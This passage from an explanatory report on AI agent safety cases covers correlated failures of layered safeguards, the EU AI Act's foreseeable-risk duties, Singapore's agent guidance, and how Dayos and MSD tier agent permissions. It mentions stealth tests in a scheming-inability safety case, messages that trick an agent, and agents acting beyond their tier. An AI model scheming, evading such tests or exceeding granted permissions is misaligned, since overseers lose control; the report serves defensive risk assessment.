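If the failures are independent, the second factor is still one in 1,000. Both caps then fail together on one day in a million, or about once every 2,700 years.

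But suppose both caps read their limit from the same settings file, and on one day in 10,000 somebody enters the wrong figure. Both caps then fail together about once every 27 years, 100 times as often as the multiplication suggested. If the retailer knows nothing about how the failures are connected, it can rely only on

P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B),

which is one day in 1,000. The second cap may still help, but the retailer can't yet claim any credit for it.

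Separate settings, passwords and staff make shared failures less likely. The retailer can also test two layers on the same inputs. Suppose it sends 1,000 fraudulent messages through two filters, and each misses 100. If the filters failed independently, about ten messages, or 1%, would get past both. If 60 do, the combined failure rate is 6%.

Pieces of evidence can also depend on one another. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that DeepMind's stealth tests were less independent than a reader might assume from their number. If ten tests share a flaw, together they may support a claim little better than one test would.

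The retailer can set a cautious limit for the whole case by adding the probabilities that each of its three claims is false. Unlike multiplying probabilities, this doesn't require the claims to be independent. If each claim has at most a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 15%.

### Foreseeable risks and limits by design

The EU's AI Act starts from a list of risks. Providers of high-risk AI systems must identify and analyse the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and any further risks that monitoring reveals once the system is in use.

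These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 in listed areas such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but its case shows how the standard works.

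The "reasonably foreseeable" standard does not require a provider to predict every failure. Any provider could foresee that some message will trick the agent, but not exactly which one. The standard is therefore easier to apply to losses and hazards than to an agent's individual actions. It can also become more demanding over time, because a provider can hardly call a kind of failure unforeseeable once other companies have reported it.

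The Act requires providers to list risks, to eliminate or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. A limit that a provider adopts for one listed risk may also stop unlisted ones, as a refund cap does.

Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties. Jackson and colleagues observe that the EU's code of practice for these providers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term. They see risk models and safety cases as complementary, because a risk model supplies probabilities and severities that a safety case organises into an argument about deployment.

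Singapore's framework, which is guidance rather than law, emphasises limits more. IMDA advises organisations to assess whether a task suits an agent, then restrict the agent's tools, autonomy and area of impact. It prefers limits in code to instructions in a prompt, and its advice on one open-source agent includes attempting forbidden actions to check that the restrictions work. Listing risks and setting limits make up for each other's gaps. Even with a thorough list of risks, a retailer could lose far more than it expected if it had no cap. If it relied on the cap alone, it might never notice that it was refusing valid claims.

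### How two companies match limits to risk

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, built an agent to handle its internal IT tickets. Before launch, the company scored every type of ticket on how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse the mistake, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to assign each type to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
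|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the ticket with the user's confirmation but no engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, updates to accounting categories | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Releases of new software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

A reviewer audits a sample of Tier 1 tickets every two weeks. According to Dayos, replacing its old ticketing system took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study gives no error rates, so it shows how a company can divide up the work but not how safe the result is.

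The tiers protect the company only if each ticket ends up in the right one. A request for access belongs to Tier 1 and a change to permissions to Tier 3, but an employee who asks to open a payroll folder may be asking for both. The agent judges each ticket's urgency and complexity, so it could put the ticket in the wrong tier. This mistake does little harm if the agent's account can't change sensitive permissions, but otherwise the tier is only an instruction, and the account's limits won't stop the agent from making the change.

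Dayos also treats every Tier 1 action as reversible, and so assumes that reviewers can correct errors without lasting damage. An engineer can reverse the setting, but not always its effects. For example, withdrawing access granted by mistake doesn't retrieve files that somebody copied during the two weeks before the audit.

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, assigns each of its agents to one of five levels of agency, based on factors such as what the agent can do, what data it can use and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick approval process, and those in the middle need an AI impact assessment. Agents at the higher levels need a review of how they fit into the company's systems, with testing where appropriate. MSD is also building software that enforces rules on agents while they run, and won't enable the higher levels until that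 software is in place.

Much of this assessment relies on facts that MSD can check before an agent starts, such as its permissions, rather than on a forecast of its behaviour. However, an agent's level can become out of date if it later gets a new tool, so MSD would have to reassess it whenever its permissions change.

By default, MSD also lets agents that come with other companies' software act only within that software. An agent in a scheduling product, for example, could not act on MSD's clinical records in another system. An assessor therefore has fewer routes between systems to check. The agent could still damage anything it can reach inside its own product, so MSD needs separate limits there.
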